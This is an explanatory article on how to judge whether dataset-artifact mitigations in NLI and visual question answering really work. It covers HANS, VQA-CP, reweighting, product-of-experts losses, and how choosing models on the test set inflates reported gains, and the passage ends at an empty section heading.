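# How to judge whether a dataset-artifact mitigation worked: challenge sets, model selection and held-out tests

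## What is an artifact mitigation, and how is its success usually claimed?

A dataset artifact is a surface pattern that predicts the label in one dataset without being part of the task. Models readily learn such patterns because any pattern that gives the right answer on most training examples lowers the training loss. The model then scores well on in-distribution data, meaning data from the same source as its training set, but fails on out-of-distribution data where the pattern no longer holds. An artifact mitigation is a change to the training procedure or the data meant to make a model rely less on artifacts. Many papers call artifacts dataset bias, shortcuts or spurious correlations, and call mitigation debiasing. The usual evidence that a mitigation worked is a higher score on a challenge set, a test set in which relying on a particular artifact gives wrong answers. That score can rise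 for several reasons, only some of which mean the mitigation worked.

Much of the research concerns natural language inference (NLI). A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. The standard training set is MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), with 392,702 sentence pairs from crowd workers. SNLI, from Stanford, is an older dataset of the same kind.

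### Two artifacts in the NLI datasets

One artifact appears in the hypothesis alone. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) gives the example of the premise "Kids work at computers with a teacher's help" and the hypothesis "There is no teacher in the room". The right label is contradiction, but in some NLI datasets words such as "no", "not" and "nobody" appear with that label so often that a model can get this pair right without reading the premise.

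The other artifact is word overlap between the two sentences. For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model can predict this label by working out who paid whom, or by noticing that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. If the two nouns in the premise are swapped, a model that relies on overlap will still predict entailment, which is now wrong. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the MNLI training pairs with full overlap and found 2,158 that support the rule "overlap means entailment" and 261 that contradict it. Even those 261 are weak counterevidence, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model can handle these with a rule about negation and keep the overlap rule.

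A hypothesis that repeats the premise's words is more likely to follow from it, in MNLI and probably in ordinary prose too. The mistake is treating this overlap as sufficient for entailment, but a mitigation that made a model ignore shared words altogether would also do harm.

### The HANS challenge set

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to catch models that use overlap in this way. It targets three heuristics.

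| Heuristic | What a model using it assumes | A pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase in its parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. |

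Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it, but the examples do not overlap. In the lexical overlap part, for instance, the hypothesis is never also a subsequence of the premise. For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. That makes thirty subcategories and 30,000 pairs, half entailment and half non-entailment. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that plausibility gives no clue to the label. For constructions that depend on a particular verb, they used only verbs that appear in the relevant sentence patterns at least 50 times in MNLI.

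HANS has two labels (entailment and non-entailment) where MNLI has three, because neutral and contradiction are hard to tell apart on the HANS sentence pairs. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor could also have helped the judge (neutral), but a reader would normally take the sentence to imply that he did not (contradiction). To score an MNLI model on HANS, one takes its highest-scoring label and counts both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities instead makes little difference, because the models nearly always put more than half of the probability on a single label.

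Chance accuracy on HANS is 50%. A model that always follows the heuristics also scores 50%, because it answers entailment every time and is right on half of the pairs. Guessing and complete reliance on overlap therefore give the same overall score, so the two halves have to be examined separately. When McCoy and colleagues did this for four systems trained on MNLI, accuracy was close to perfect on the entailment half and below 10% in most parts of the other half. BERT, a pretrained language model from Google and the strongest of the four, scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object. People also find HANS harder than MNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on the two labels (75% and 77%), so they were probably not using the same heuristics.

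Three other challenge sets recur in this literature. FEVER-Symmetric tests fact verification, where a system judges a claim against a passage of evidence. Every claim appears with each label, so guessing from the claim's wording is no better than chance. PAWS tests paraphrase detection with pairs of sentences that use nearly the same words, most of which are not paraphrases. The "hard" subsets of SNLI and MNLI contain the test pairs that a classifier gets wrong when it sees only the hypothesis.

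### How the main mitigations work

The most direct mitigation is to add counterexamples to the training data. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to MNLI, about 8% of MNLI's size, and most of the retrained systems then did very well on HANS. A good score on a test is weaker evidence once the test's templates are in the training set. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, noted that such additions easily solve HANS, and looked for methods that leave the training data unchanged.

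Those methods start from a bias-only model, a weak model that is given only the artifact. For word overlap, Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier with five inputs: whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all of its words appear in the premise, the share that do, and the average and maximum distance in meaning between the words of the two sentences. For hypothesis artifacts, the bias-only model is a classifier that uses only the hypothesis. The bias-only model's predictions on the training set show which examples can be solved using the artifact alone.

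The main model assigns probability $p_k$ to label $k$, the bias-only model assigns it probability $b_k$, and the true label is $y$. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_y$.

Example reweighting multiplies that loss by one minus the bias-only model's probability for the true label:

$$L = -(1-b_y)\,\log p_y$$

An example that can be answered confidently from the artifact alone then gets almost no weight. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raise the weight to a power $\gamma$, set to 2 by default, and call the result debiased focal loss. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives plain reweighting.

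Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities label by label, rescales them to sum to one, and computes the loss on the product:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{p_k\,b_k}{\sum_j p_j\,b_j}, \qquad L = -\log \hat p_y$$

Training updates the main model through this combined prediction. At test time the bias-only model is gone and the main model answers alone.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the training set pairs the premise "The lawyer was advised by the actor" with the hypothesis "The actor advised the lawyer", labeled entailment. Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so the bias-only model gives 0.8 to entailment and 0.1 to each of the other labels. The main model, partway through training, gives 0.5 to entailment, 0.3 to neutral and 0.2 to contradiction. The ordinary loss is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$. Reweighting multiplies this loss by 0.2, which reduces it to 0.14. The product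 of experts instead multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label, giving 0.40, 0.03 and 0.02. These rescale to 0.89, 0.07 and 0.04, so the loss is $-\ln 0.89 = 0.12$. With either method, the main model learns much less from this example than it would with the ordinary loss.

In the second example, all the probabilities stay the same, but overlap is misleading. The pair is "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", and the label is neutral. The table gives the loss for both pairs and, in brackets, how strongly training pushes up the main model's raw score for the true label.

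| Method | Overlap gives the right label | Overlap gives the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.69 (0.50) | 1.20 (0.70) |
| Reweighting | 0.14 (0.10) | 1.08 (0.63) |
| Product of experts | 0.12 (0.11) | 2.71 (0.93) |

Reweighting can only reduce an example's influence, whereas the product of experts also increases the influence of counterexamples. Reweighting also helped little when Clark and colleagues added an artificial token to MNLI that usually rules out one label without favouring either of the other two. The bias-only model then gave the right label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal. On test data with a randomised token, accuracy was 68.1% with no mitigation, 70.4% with reweighting and 77.3% with the product of experts.

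The product of experts is justified probabilistically if the artifact and the rest of the example are independent given the label. The probability of a label given the whole example is then proportional to its probability given the rest, times its probability given the artifact, divided by how common the label is. MNLI's labels are equally common, so the division has no effect there. The bias-only model supplies the probability given the artifact, so the main model should learn the probability given the rest. The independence assumption often fails. In another synthetic test, Clark and colleagues added a second marker that showed whether the artificial token was reliable. Where it was unreliable, the main model learned to cancel out the bias-only model. It gave the label that the token indicated an average probability of 22.5%, when ignoring the token would give 33%. They therefore proposed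 a variant, the learned mixin, in which the main model also learns how much weight to give the bias-only model on each example. A second version adds a penalty that stops the main model from setting this weight to zero, and they chose the penalty's strength on the test set.

All of these methods throw away some of the training signal from examples that the artifact can solve, and in-distribution accuracy often drops. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, set out to avoid the loss with confidence regularisation, which goes as follows. Train a model in the ordinary way and call it the teacher. Record its probabilities $t_k$ for every training example. Flatten them according to $\beta = b_y$, the bias-only model's probability for the true label:

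$$s_k = \frac{t_k^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_j t_j^{\,1-\beta}}$$

A fresh copy of the model then learns to reproduce the flattened probabilities by minimizing the loss $-\sum_k s_k \log p_k$. When $\beta$ is 0, the teacher's probabilities stay unchanged, and as $\beta$ approaches 1, they approach one third each. For the first pair above, with $\beta = 0.8$, a teacher probability of 0.95 for entailment becomes a target of 0.51. The new model still learns that the answer is entailment, but with less confidence, and every example stays in training.

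### The usual table

Most of the evidence for these methods compares accuracy on MNLI and on HANS with and without the mitigation. The table below shows Clark and colleagues' BERT results, averaged over eight training runs. They reported scores separately for each heuristic and label, and the last two columns average those scores over the three heuristics.

| Training of BERT | MNLI | HANS | HANS, entailment half | HANS, non-entailment half |
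|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 84.24 | 62.40 | 98.4 | 26.4 |
| Reweighting | 83.54 | 69.19 | 77.7 | 60.6 |
| Product of experts | 82.97 | 67.92 | 64.7 | 71.2 |
| Learned mixin | 84.29 | 64.00 | 98.1 | 29.9 |
| Learned mixin with penalty | 83.97 | 66.15 | 96.1 | 36.2 |

In the two columns that papers usually print in the main text, reweighting gains nearly seven points on HANS and loses less than one on MNLI. Later papers had similar tables. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raised the HANS score from 61.9% to 69.3% with debiased focal loss, and Utama and colleagues raised it from 61.1% to 69.1% with confidence regularisation and no loss on MNLI. Clark and colleagues noticed that HANS scores vary considerably between training runs, which affects how strongly a gain of this size supports a method.

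Few people would now build an NLI system by fine-tuning BERT. General language models can do the task from a written instruction, without being fine-tuned on MNLI. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) asked GPT-4o, a now-old OpenAI model from 2024, to label both datasets without any worked examples. It scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. They cite 75% on HANS for the earlier ChatGPT-3.5. These scores are much better than BERT's, though still short of the linguists' 97%, and because HANS has been public since 2019, its templates may well have been in the training text. The MNLI score also depends on how the model's answer is measured. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) uses the probabilities of GPT-4o's answer words and reports 81.5%, below the 87.8% of a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Small models have not improved much. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of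 Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 52.3% on HANS, barely above chance, with a few worked examples in its prompt.

The systems have changed, but this form of evidence is still in use. *UNMASK* (2026) proposes a way to discover artifacts automatically, then applies a product of experts to BERT. Its NLI table again reports results on both MNLI (84.6% without mitigation, 83.7% with) and HANS (52.4% without, 63.8% with). Its BERT without mitigation scores ten points lower on HANS than that of Clark and colleagues. Min and colleagues also got 52% from BERT, averaged over ten runs. So two laboratories' baselines can differ by as much as the gain either might report.

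### Three claims that rest on it

Authors use a table of this kind to support claims of very different size, often without saying which one they mean.

The smallest claim is that the model relies less on the targeted artifact. Supporting it requires a gain where overlap misleads without a comparable loss where overlap points to the right answer. Reweighting raised the non-entailment half of HANS by 34 points and lowered the entailment half by 21, so a good part of the change is in how often the model answers entailment. The claim also needs other kinds of test pairs, because overlap is always complete in HANS, which therefore can't be used to measure how the model's answers change as overlap varies. McCoy and colleagues ran one such test after adding their HANS-like pairs to the training data. They used another group's sentences about comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"),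 which have a different vocabulary and a construction absent from HANS. BERT improved dramatically on short pairs and modestly on long ones, which is decent evidence for the claim. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried a more direct measure, the correlation across examples between the main model's loss and the bias-only model's loss, and found that their mitigations lowered it. I would put less weight on this by itself, since the correlation can also fall because the model has become worse on examples that the artifact solves.

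A larger claim is that the model relies less on artifacts in general. Testing this requires an artifact that played no part in designing or tuning the mitigation. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues ran such tests, and their results go against the claim. BERT models with a mitigation for hypothesis artifacts scored 60.4% and 60.6% on HANS, no better than the untreated model's 61.9%. Models with a mitigation for overlap gained at most 0.4 points on the hard subset of MNLI. Only training against both artifacts at once brought clear gains on both test sets. A model can also replace one artifact with another. When McCoy and colleagues included non-entailed passives but no entailed ones in their added training pairs, BERT's accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means non-entailment.

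The broadest claim is that the model has become better at the task itself. Evidence for this should include gains on many datasets that do not share the training set's artifacts, and no new errors on examples that the model used to get right. Utama and colleagues ask for the latter, arguing that if better reasoning explains the improvement, the model should stay accurate on the cases it already solved, including those where the artifact helps. The reweighted and product-of-experts models in the table above fail that test on the entailment half of HANS. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested for broad gains by training BERT on SNLI and evaluating it on twelve other datasets. Both of their mitigations helped on all ten that do not come from MNLI, but eighteen of the twenty gains were under two points. They also chose the strength of the mitigation separately for each dataset, using that dataset's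 own development data, while the untreated model had no such setting to tune.

A gain on HANS alone is not enough to support this claim. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* interprets a rise on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9%, after a few of Gemma's internal components were amplified, as better NLI performance. When Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o a graph of each sentence's meaning along with the sentence, HANS accuracy rose more, from 82% to 87%, but MNLI accuracy fell from 91% to 75%. They found that the graphs exaggerated small differences in wording, and GPT-4o answered non-entailment more often, whether or not the meaning had changed.

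## What happens when the test set chooses the model?

Clark and colleagues used test-set scores to choose the strength of the penalty in their learned mixin. This was common practice in visual question answering (VQA), where a system answers a question about an image by picking from a list of a thousand or more answers. Teney, Kafle and colleagues examined the practice on VQA-CP, the field's standard challenge set, in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020). They showed that on some types of question, random guesses could beat every published method they compared.

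The artifact here is the opening of the question. Grand and Belinkov (2019) point out in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* that in the first version of the VQA dataset, "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "yes" to 87% of those that begin "Do you see a". A model can do well on such questions without using the image. The second version, VQA v2, pairs each question with two images that have different answers. Yes and no are now about equally common, but questions with openings like "What sport is" still have a few dominant answers.

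### How VQA-CP divides the questions

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) made VQA-CP (for "changing priors") by re-splitting the VQA questions. They pooled the training and validation questions and sorted them into 65 types by their first few words, such as "What color is the" or "Is there a". They then put all questions with the same type and the same answer together in either the training set or the test set. So "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" are always in the same set if the answer to both is "white", but "What color is the dog?" with the answer "black" may be in the other set. There is one version of VQA-CP for each version of VQA, and the numbers below are for the second unless stated otherwise.

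Agrawal and colleagues used a greedy procedure to assign clusters to the training and test sets, although Teney and colleagues describe the assignment as random. The procedure adds a cluster to the test set, then adds to the training set the unassigned cluster that covers the most test-set words still missing from training. It repeats these steps until the test set has about a third of the data, and the remaining clusters go to training. The resulting split has 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. Because 99% of the content words in the test questions also appear in training questions, unfamiliar words explain few of the errors.

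Since no cluster is in both the training and test sets, an answer that dominates a question type in training is rare for that type in the test set. For "what sport", the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test set. For yes/no questions, the answer distribution is almost completely reversed, because there is only one other answer. The reversal is not complete because several people answered each question and they sometimes disagreed. A rule that always gives the most common training answer for the question type scores 32.06% on VQA v2 and 8.76% on VQA-CP. Systems that use the image also did much worse on VQA-CP. The accuracy of Stacked Attention Networks, a widely used model at the time, fell from 52.02% to 24.96%.

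### Three objections to how researchers used it

Teney and colleagues first object that most methods rely on knowing how the split was made. Ordinary datasets assign questions to training or test at random, but VQA-CP assigns them according to the question type $T$ and the answer $A$. A VQA model should learn $P(A \mid Q, V)$, the probability of an answer given the question $Q$ and the image $V$. Many methods for VQA-CP in effect learn $P(A \mid Q, V, T, S)$, where $S$ indicates whether the question belongs to training or test.

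Some of these methods use the question type directly. For VQA, the bias-only model in Clark and colleagues' learned mixin is a table of how often each answer occurs with each question type. Others discourage the main model from predicting the answer from the question alone. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee, 2018) trains a second model to answer from the main model's encoding of the question, while training the main model to produce encodings on which the second model fails. Teney and colleagues object that many such methods would need considerable rework if the artifact were elsewhere, such as in the image.

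This objection seems too broad. A mitigation that targets an artifact has to use some knowledge of that artifact, which is fine if the only claim is that the model relies less on question types. The objection is much stronger against a method that goes further and makes the model answer against the training pattern, which helps only where the pattern reverses.

The second objection is that researchers used the test set for model selection. VQA-CP has no validation set, so most researchers tuned their hyperparameters, and often the stopping point too, on the test questions. The third objection concerns in-distribution accuracy. To show that a mitigation does no harm on ordinary data, researchers usually trained a second copy of the model on VQA v2 and tested it there. But yes and no answers are balanced in VQA v2, so a method that reverses the training frequencies has almost nothing to reverse,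 and the damage it does on VQA-CP does not appear in the results.

Teney and colleagues reviewed eleven published methods and found that each objection applied to almost all of them. Two of the exceptions on model selection were earlier methods by Teney and co-authors, which used validation questions held out from the training set. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) later gave a similar list of sixteen methods published up to 2021.

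| Objection | Methods open to it | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on how the split was made | 14 of 16 | HINT, SCR |
| Chosen on the test set | 14 of 16 | Grand and Belinkov, Unshuffling |
| In-distribution accuracy measured after retraining | 15 of 16 | Unshuffling |

The count in the second row should be fifteen. Grand and Belinkov used held-out training questions to decide when to stop training, but they write that they chose between models on the test set. The two exceptions in the first row, HINT and SCR, train on human annotations of the relevant image regions. These annotations exist for only some of the training questions, and Teney and colleagues noticed that the answers to those questions are distributed more like the test answers than the training answers as a whole are. This may have helped HINT and SCR, but Teney and colleagues knew of nobody who had measured how much.

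### High scores from guessing

Teney and colleagues built several baselines, which they describe as having no practical use, to show how much a method could gain from the split alone. The simplest counts how often each answer occurs with each question type in training, then draws an answer at random in proportion to those counts. A variant draws in inverse proportion to the counts, leaving out answers that are very rare in training or never occur with the question type. Both ignore the image and everything in the question after its first few words.

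Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "no" is the answer to 90% of the "Is there a" questions in training and to 10% of those in the test set. An answer drawn at random from the training frequencies is right with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. Inverting the frequencies gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and the draw is then right 82% of the time. The measured scores for yes/no questions are close to these, at 25.87% and 83.25%.

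The other baselines start from BUTD (bottom-up top-down attention), a standard VQA model that attends to the objects detected in an image. One of them outputs the trained model's second choice instead of its first. For a yes/no question, the second choice is nearly always the opposite answer. The table compares these baselines with the two versions of the learned mixin. The last column gives the same trained model's in-distribution accuracy, measured on 8,000 questions that Teney and colleagues held out from the VQA-CP training set.

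| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | Whole test set | In-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mixin | 72.78 | 14.61 | 45.58 | 48.78 | not reported |
| Learned mixin with penalty | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 | 52.01 | not reported |
| Random answers | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 10.44 | 37.62 |
| Random answers, inverted | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 31.81 | 24.35 |
| BUTD | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 38.82 | 64.73 |
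| BUTD, top answer masked | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 40.61 | 30.90 |

Among the published methods compared, the learned mixin scored highest on yes/no questions (72.78%), and its version with the penalty scored highest on number questions (31.12%). The inverted random answers easily beat both scores. Masking the top answer nearly doubles BUTD's yes/no score without changing the trained network. It also slightly raises accuracy on the whole test set, but in-distribution accuracy falls by more than half.

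On the remaining questions, which the dataset calls "other", random answers are almost always wrong because there are over a thousand possible answers. A gain on these questions is better evidence that a model uses the image more.

The usual check on VQA v2 would have shown very little of this. When Teney and colleagues took the answer counts from VQA v2 instead, the ordinary random answers scored 65.55% on its yes/no questions and the inverted answers scored 64.11%. On the questions held out from VQA-CP training, the ordinary answers scored 70.10% and the inverted answers 55.36%.

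### Choosing the strength of a mitigation

One more baseline, the random-image regulariser, resembles the published mitigations and has a setting to tune. For each training question $q_i$ with image $v_i$ and answer $a_i$, it makes a copy in which the image is $\tilde v_i$, taken at random from another question. Training then minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(q_i, v_i, a_i) + \lambda \sum_i p(a_i \mid q_i, \tilde v_i)$$

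where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss, $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer when it has the wrong image, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second sum counts.

The idea sounds reasonable, since a model without the right image has no grounds for confidence. But the second sum is smallest when the right answer gets no probability at all, which is different from being unsure. Take the "Is there a" questions again, with "no" as the answer to 90% of them in training. If the model gives "no" a probability of $u$ when the image is wrong, the average penalty is

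$$0.9u + 0.1(1-u) = 0.1 + 0.8u$$

which is lowest at $u = 0$. The penalty therefore pushes the model towards "yes", the rare answer in training and the common one in the test set. If the training answers were evenly divided, the average penalty would be 0.5 for every value of $u$ and would push the model neither way. This explains why a copy retrained on the balanced VQA v2 looks almost unharmed.

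Teney and colleagues trained models with a range of values for $\lambda$. The table shows BUTD without the regulariser, the model with the best test accuracy on "other" questions, and the model with the best test accuracy overall.

| | No regulariser | λ = 5 | λ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 38.82 | 51.15 | 55.37 |
| Yes/no | 42.98 | 75.06 | 83.89 |
| Number | 12.18 | 24.30 | 41.60 |
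| Other | 43.95 | 45.99 | 44.20 |
| In-distribution | 64.73 | 59.28 | 54.24 |
| VQA v2, after retraining | 59.93 | 59.22 | 57.24 |

Someone who selects on overall test accuracy takes $\lambda = 12$ and can report a gain of 16.6 points, enough to beat all the published methods in the comparison. The accuracies in the table imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes/no, 15% are number and 56% are "other". Of the 16.6 points, about 11.9 come from yes/no questions, 4.5 from number questions and 0.1 from "other" questions. In-distribution accuracy falls by 10.5 points, but by only 2.7 after retraining on VQA v2.

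Selecting on "other" questions gives $\lambda = 5$, where the model gains 2.0 points on those questions and loses 5.5 in-distribution. Selecting on the overall score gives $\lambda = 12$, which raises that score by another 4.2 points but does worse than $\lambda = 5$ on both "other" questions and in-distribution data.

Teney and colleagues see the small gain on "other" questions as a sign of real improvement. They also trained and tested models on those questions alone, and the largest gain was again 2.0 points, with $\lambda = 4$. All values of $\lambda$ from 2 to 6 gave between 47.5% and 48.0%, against 45.96% without the regulariser, so the gain probably doesn't depend on one lucky setting. But the evidence is weaker than it could be, because they chose these weights on the test set too. They also followed a practice they call flawed, reporting every learned model at the epoch where it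 did best on the test set.

The same calculation applies to published results. Adding the penalty to the learned mixin raised its overall score by 3.2 points, about 2.5 of them from number questions. The first method for VQA-CP, which Agrawal and colleagues published with the dataset, shows the same pattern. It beat Stacked Attention Networks, the model it builds on, by 6.3 points, about 5.7 of them from yes/no questions. They tried four other random versions of the split and found an average gain of 7.1 points, but every split made by this procedure separates the answers in the same way. Their model also did 3.1 points better on the yes/no questions of VQA v2, which is better evidence that part of the gain was real, because reversing the training frequencies would not help there.

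### Why an out-of-distribution test set gives away more

Selecting on an ordinary test set also inflates the result, but usually only slightly. The winning model was partly lucky with those particular questions, and luck matters less as the test set grows. With 220,000 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the sampling error is about 0.1 points. If twenty models were equally good, the best score would be about 0.2 points above their average. The 4.2 points gained by raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 12 far exceed this, and a bigger test set would not remove them.

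A researcher can learn the direction of the shift from scores on an out-of-distribution test set. On in-distribution data, following the training frequencies helps on both the training set and the test set, so the test scores add little to what the training data already showed. An out-of-distribution test is meant to imitate a situation where nobody knows how the new data will differ, and the link between question type and answer might weaken, disappear or reverse. But one comparison is enough to find out. If BUTD gets 43% of the yes/no questions right and the same model with its top answer masked gets 82%, the answers must be mostly reversed.

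Researchers can select a model that answers against the training frequencies without intending to, or even knowing how Agrawal and colleagues built the dataset. They only have to try a range of settings and keep the one that scores best on the test set. Teney and colleagues add that the best settings for a shifted test set are likely to be far from the best settings for the training data, so there is more to gain from tuning on the test set than if the two had the same distribution. Using the test set to choose when to stop training can have the same effect. Since random answers beat the trained model on some questions, a model may score best early in training, before it has learned much.

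Si and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the effect of knowing the shift from the effect of reusing the test questions. They ran it on their own benchmark, VQA-VS, which has nine out-of-distribution test sets, each built around a different artifact. They trained BUTD with and without SSL and selected only the stopping epoch. SSL is a mitigation by Zhu and colleagues that uses mismatched pairs of images and questions. The table gives accuracy averaged over the nine test sets and four seeds.

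| Data used to choose the epoch | BUTD | BUTD with SSL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The out-of-distribution test sets | 47.08 | 47.32 | +0.24 |
| Separate validation sets with the same shifts | 46.96 | 47.22 | +0.26 |
| An in-distribution validation set | 46.80 | 45.62 | −1.18 |

Replacing the test questions with different questions that have the same shifts lowers SSL's score by only 0.1 points. Taking away knowledge of the shifts lowers it by another 1.6 points and turns a small gain into a loss. Nearly all of the inflation therefore comes from knowing the shift, which fits the argument above. The differences between the two models are small, and Si and colleagues don't report the spread across seeds, so the quarter-point gain may be noise. The effect could well be larger when researchers also use the test set to choose the mitigation's strength, as they did on VQA-CP.

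### The missing validation set

Some researchers who selected models on the test set knew this was a problem and explained why they did it. According to Grand and Belinkov, Ramakrishnan and colleagues said that VQA-CP has no validation set because it is hard to vary the answers to yes/no questions across more than two splits. With only two possible answers, one split can favour "yes" and another "no", but a third would have to resemble one of them.

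Grand and Belinkov, who studied the same kind of adversarial training, set aside 10% of the training questions for validation. They could use these to stop training before the model began to memorise examples, but not to choose the strength of the mitigation. The mitigation lowered in-distribution accuracy, so choosing its strength by validation accuracy would always have led to too weak a setting. On the first version of VQA-CP, models that did better on validation tended to do worse on the test set, with a correlation of −0.355. They considered taking a second validation set from the test questions, but rejected this because it would have given them information about the test distribution and made their results incomparable with earlier work. They instead used the test set for selection, published results for a wide range of settings, and asked for a standard validation set.

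The model chosen on the first version of VQA-CP raised test accuracy from 37.87% to 45.69%. Accuracy rose from 42.58% to 77.64% on yes/no questions but fell from 42.71% to 26.97% on "other" questions. On the validation questions, it fell from 65.79% to 46.94%.

Teney and colleagues reply that the lack of a validation set can't justify using the test set, because the benchmark exists to simulate an unknown test distribution. They recommend measuring the same trained model's in-distribution accuracy on held-out training questions, and judging methods on "other" questions only. They note that earlier work had found held-out training questions good enough for tuning hyperparameters.

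The reply is right about what a test score means after selection, but it does not fully solve the practical problem. In their own experiments, in-distribution accuracy is highest with no regulariser, so anyone who selected on that alone would never use the mitigation. Later benchmark designers disagree about what to do. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, provide a validation set with the same kind of shift as the test set, so researchers can tune for it openly. Si and colleagues reject this because in a real application the shift would be unknown until the system was in use. Both positions are defensible, but they support different claims. Tuning on a validation set with a known shift can show that a method handles that shift, but it gives little evidence about how the method handles other shifts.

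### VQA research after the critique

The NeurIPS 2020 reviews of *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* were favourable. One reviewer asked for significance estimates in the main results table and otherwise complained only that the paper was "a couple of years late". Two others asked whether different VQA datasets had the same problem.

Practice changed slowly. Si and colleagues' list includes three methods from 2021 conferences, one of them by Si himself, that are open to all three objections. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering via Distinguishing Superficially Similar Instances* (2022) still reports results on the VQA-CP test set alongside the VQA v2 validation set, and treats a gain on the first with little loss on the second as a sign of robustness. *An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2023) also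 uses VQA-CP v2 as its out-of-distribution benchmark. It reports that LXMERT, a model pretrained on images and text, gained 10 points when trained on questions with altered word sequences, without any debiasing method.

Several groups have proposed alternatives. One is Kervadec and colleagues' GQA-OOD, which leaves the training data unchanged. It groups questions by context, such as questions about the colour of a rose, and measures accuracy separately on common and rare answers within each group. A model that relies on the training frequencies does badly on rare answers, and one that simply reverses them does badly on common answers. Three mitigations designed for VQA-CP failed this test. BUTD scored 42.1% on rare answers, but 35.7% with RUBi, which adds a question-only branch during training, and 32.2% with the learned mixin. Both mitigations also lowered its accuracy on common answers.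 On VQA-CP, they had raised BUTD's accuracy from 40.1% to 44.2% and 52.0% respectively. The two comparisons differ in more than the split, however. GQA's questions are machine-generated, and Kervadec and colleagues left out the learned mixin's penalty because the method did better without it there.

VQA-VS uses human-written questions and similarly selects test questions with rare answers. One of its nine test sets is built around the question type, the same artifact as in VQA-CP. The learned mixin with its penalty improves BUTD by 10.4 points on VQA-CP but by 0.9 points on this test set, while in-distribution accuracy falls from 65.20% to 56.89%.

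The choice of benchmark can also change which approach looks better. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022) found that pretrained Transformer models lost at least 22% when moved from VQA v2 to VQA-CP, while CF-VQA, which explicitly models the language bias, lost 10%. It concluded that building in knowledge of the bias helps more than a better architecture or more pretraining. But Si and colleagues list CF-VQA among the methods open to all three objections. In their experiments, LXMERT scored below the learned mixin with penalty on VQA-CP (47.19% against 52.01%) but above it on the question-type test set of VQA-VS (36.46% against 33.36%).

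Even for a single method, the best setting can depend on the test set. LPF, a mitigation from 2021, has a hyperparameter that controls how much it reduces a model's learning from frequent examples. Si and colleagues tried LPF on BUTD at two strengths. On VQA-CP, the stronger setting scored 55.67% and the weaker one 52.07%. On the question-type test set of VQA-VS, the stronger setting scored 28.51%, the weaker one 29.92%, and BUTD with no mitigation 32.43%.

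## How did studies of text models choose the settings they reported?

Researchers who mitigate artifacts in text models have the same difficulty as those who used VQA-CP. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues point out that HANS has no development (validation) set, and Utama and colleagues say that challenge sets often lack one. Even so, selecting settings on the test set was less common in these studies than in VQA. Across seven papers from 2019 to 2025, only Clark and colleagues say outright that they did it, though two other groups appear to have done it for some of their scores. Challenge sets also influence results less directly when researchers choose among variants of a method, borrow settings from earlier papers, or build on years of work that used the same test.

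### Seven papers compared

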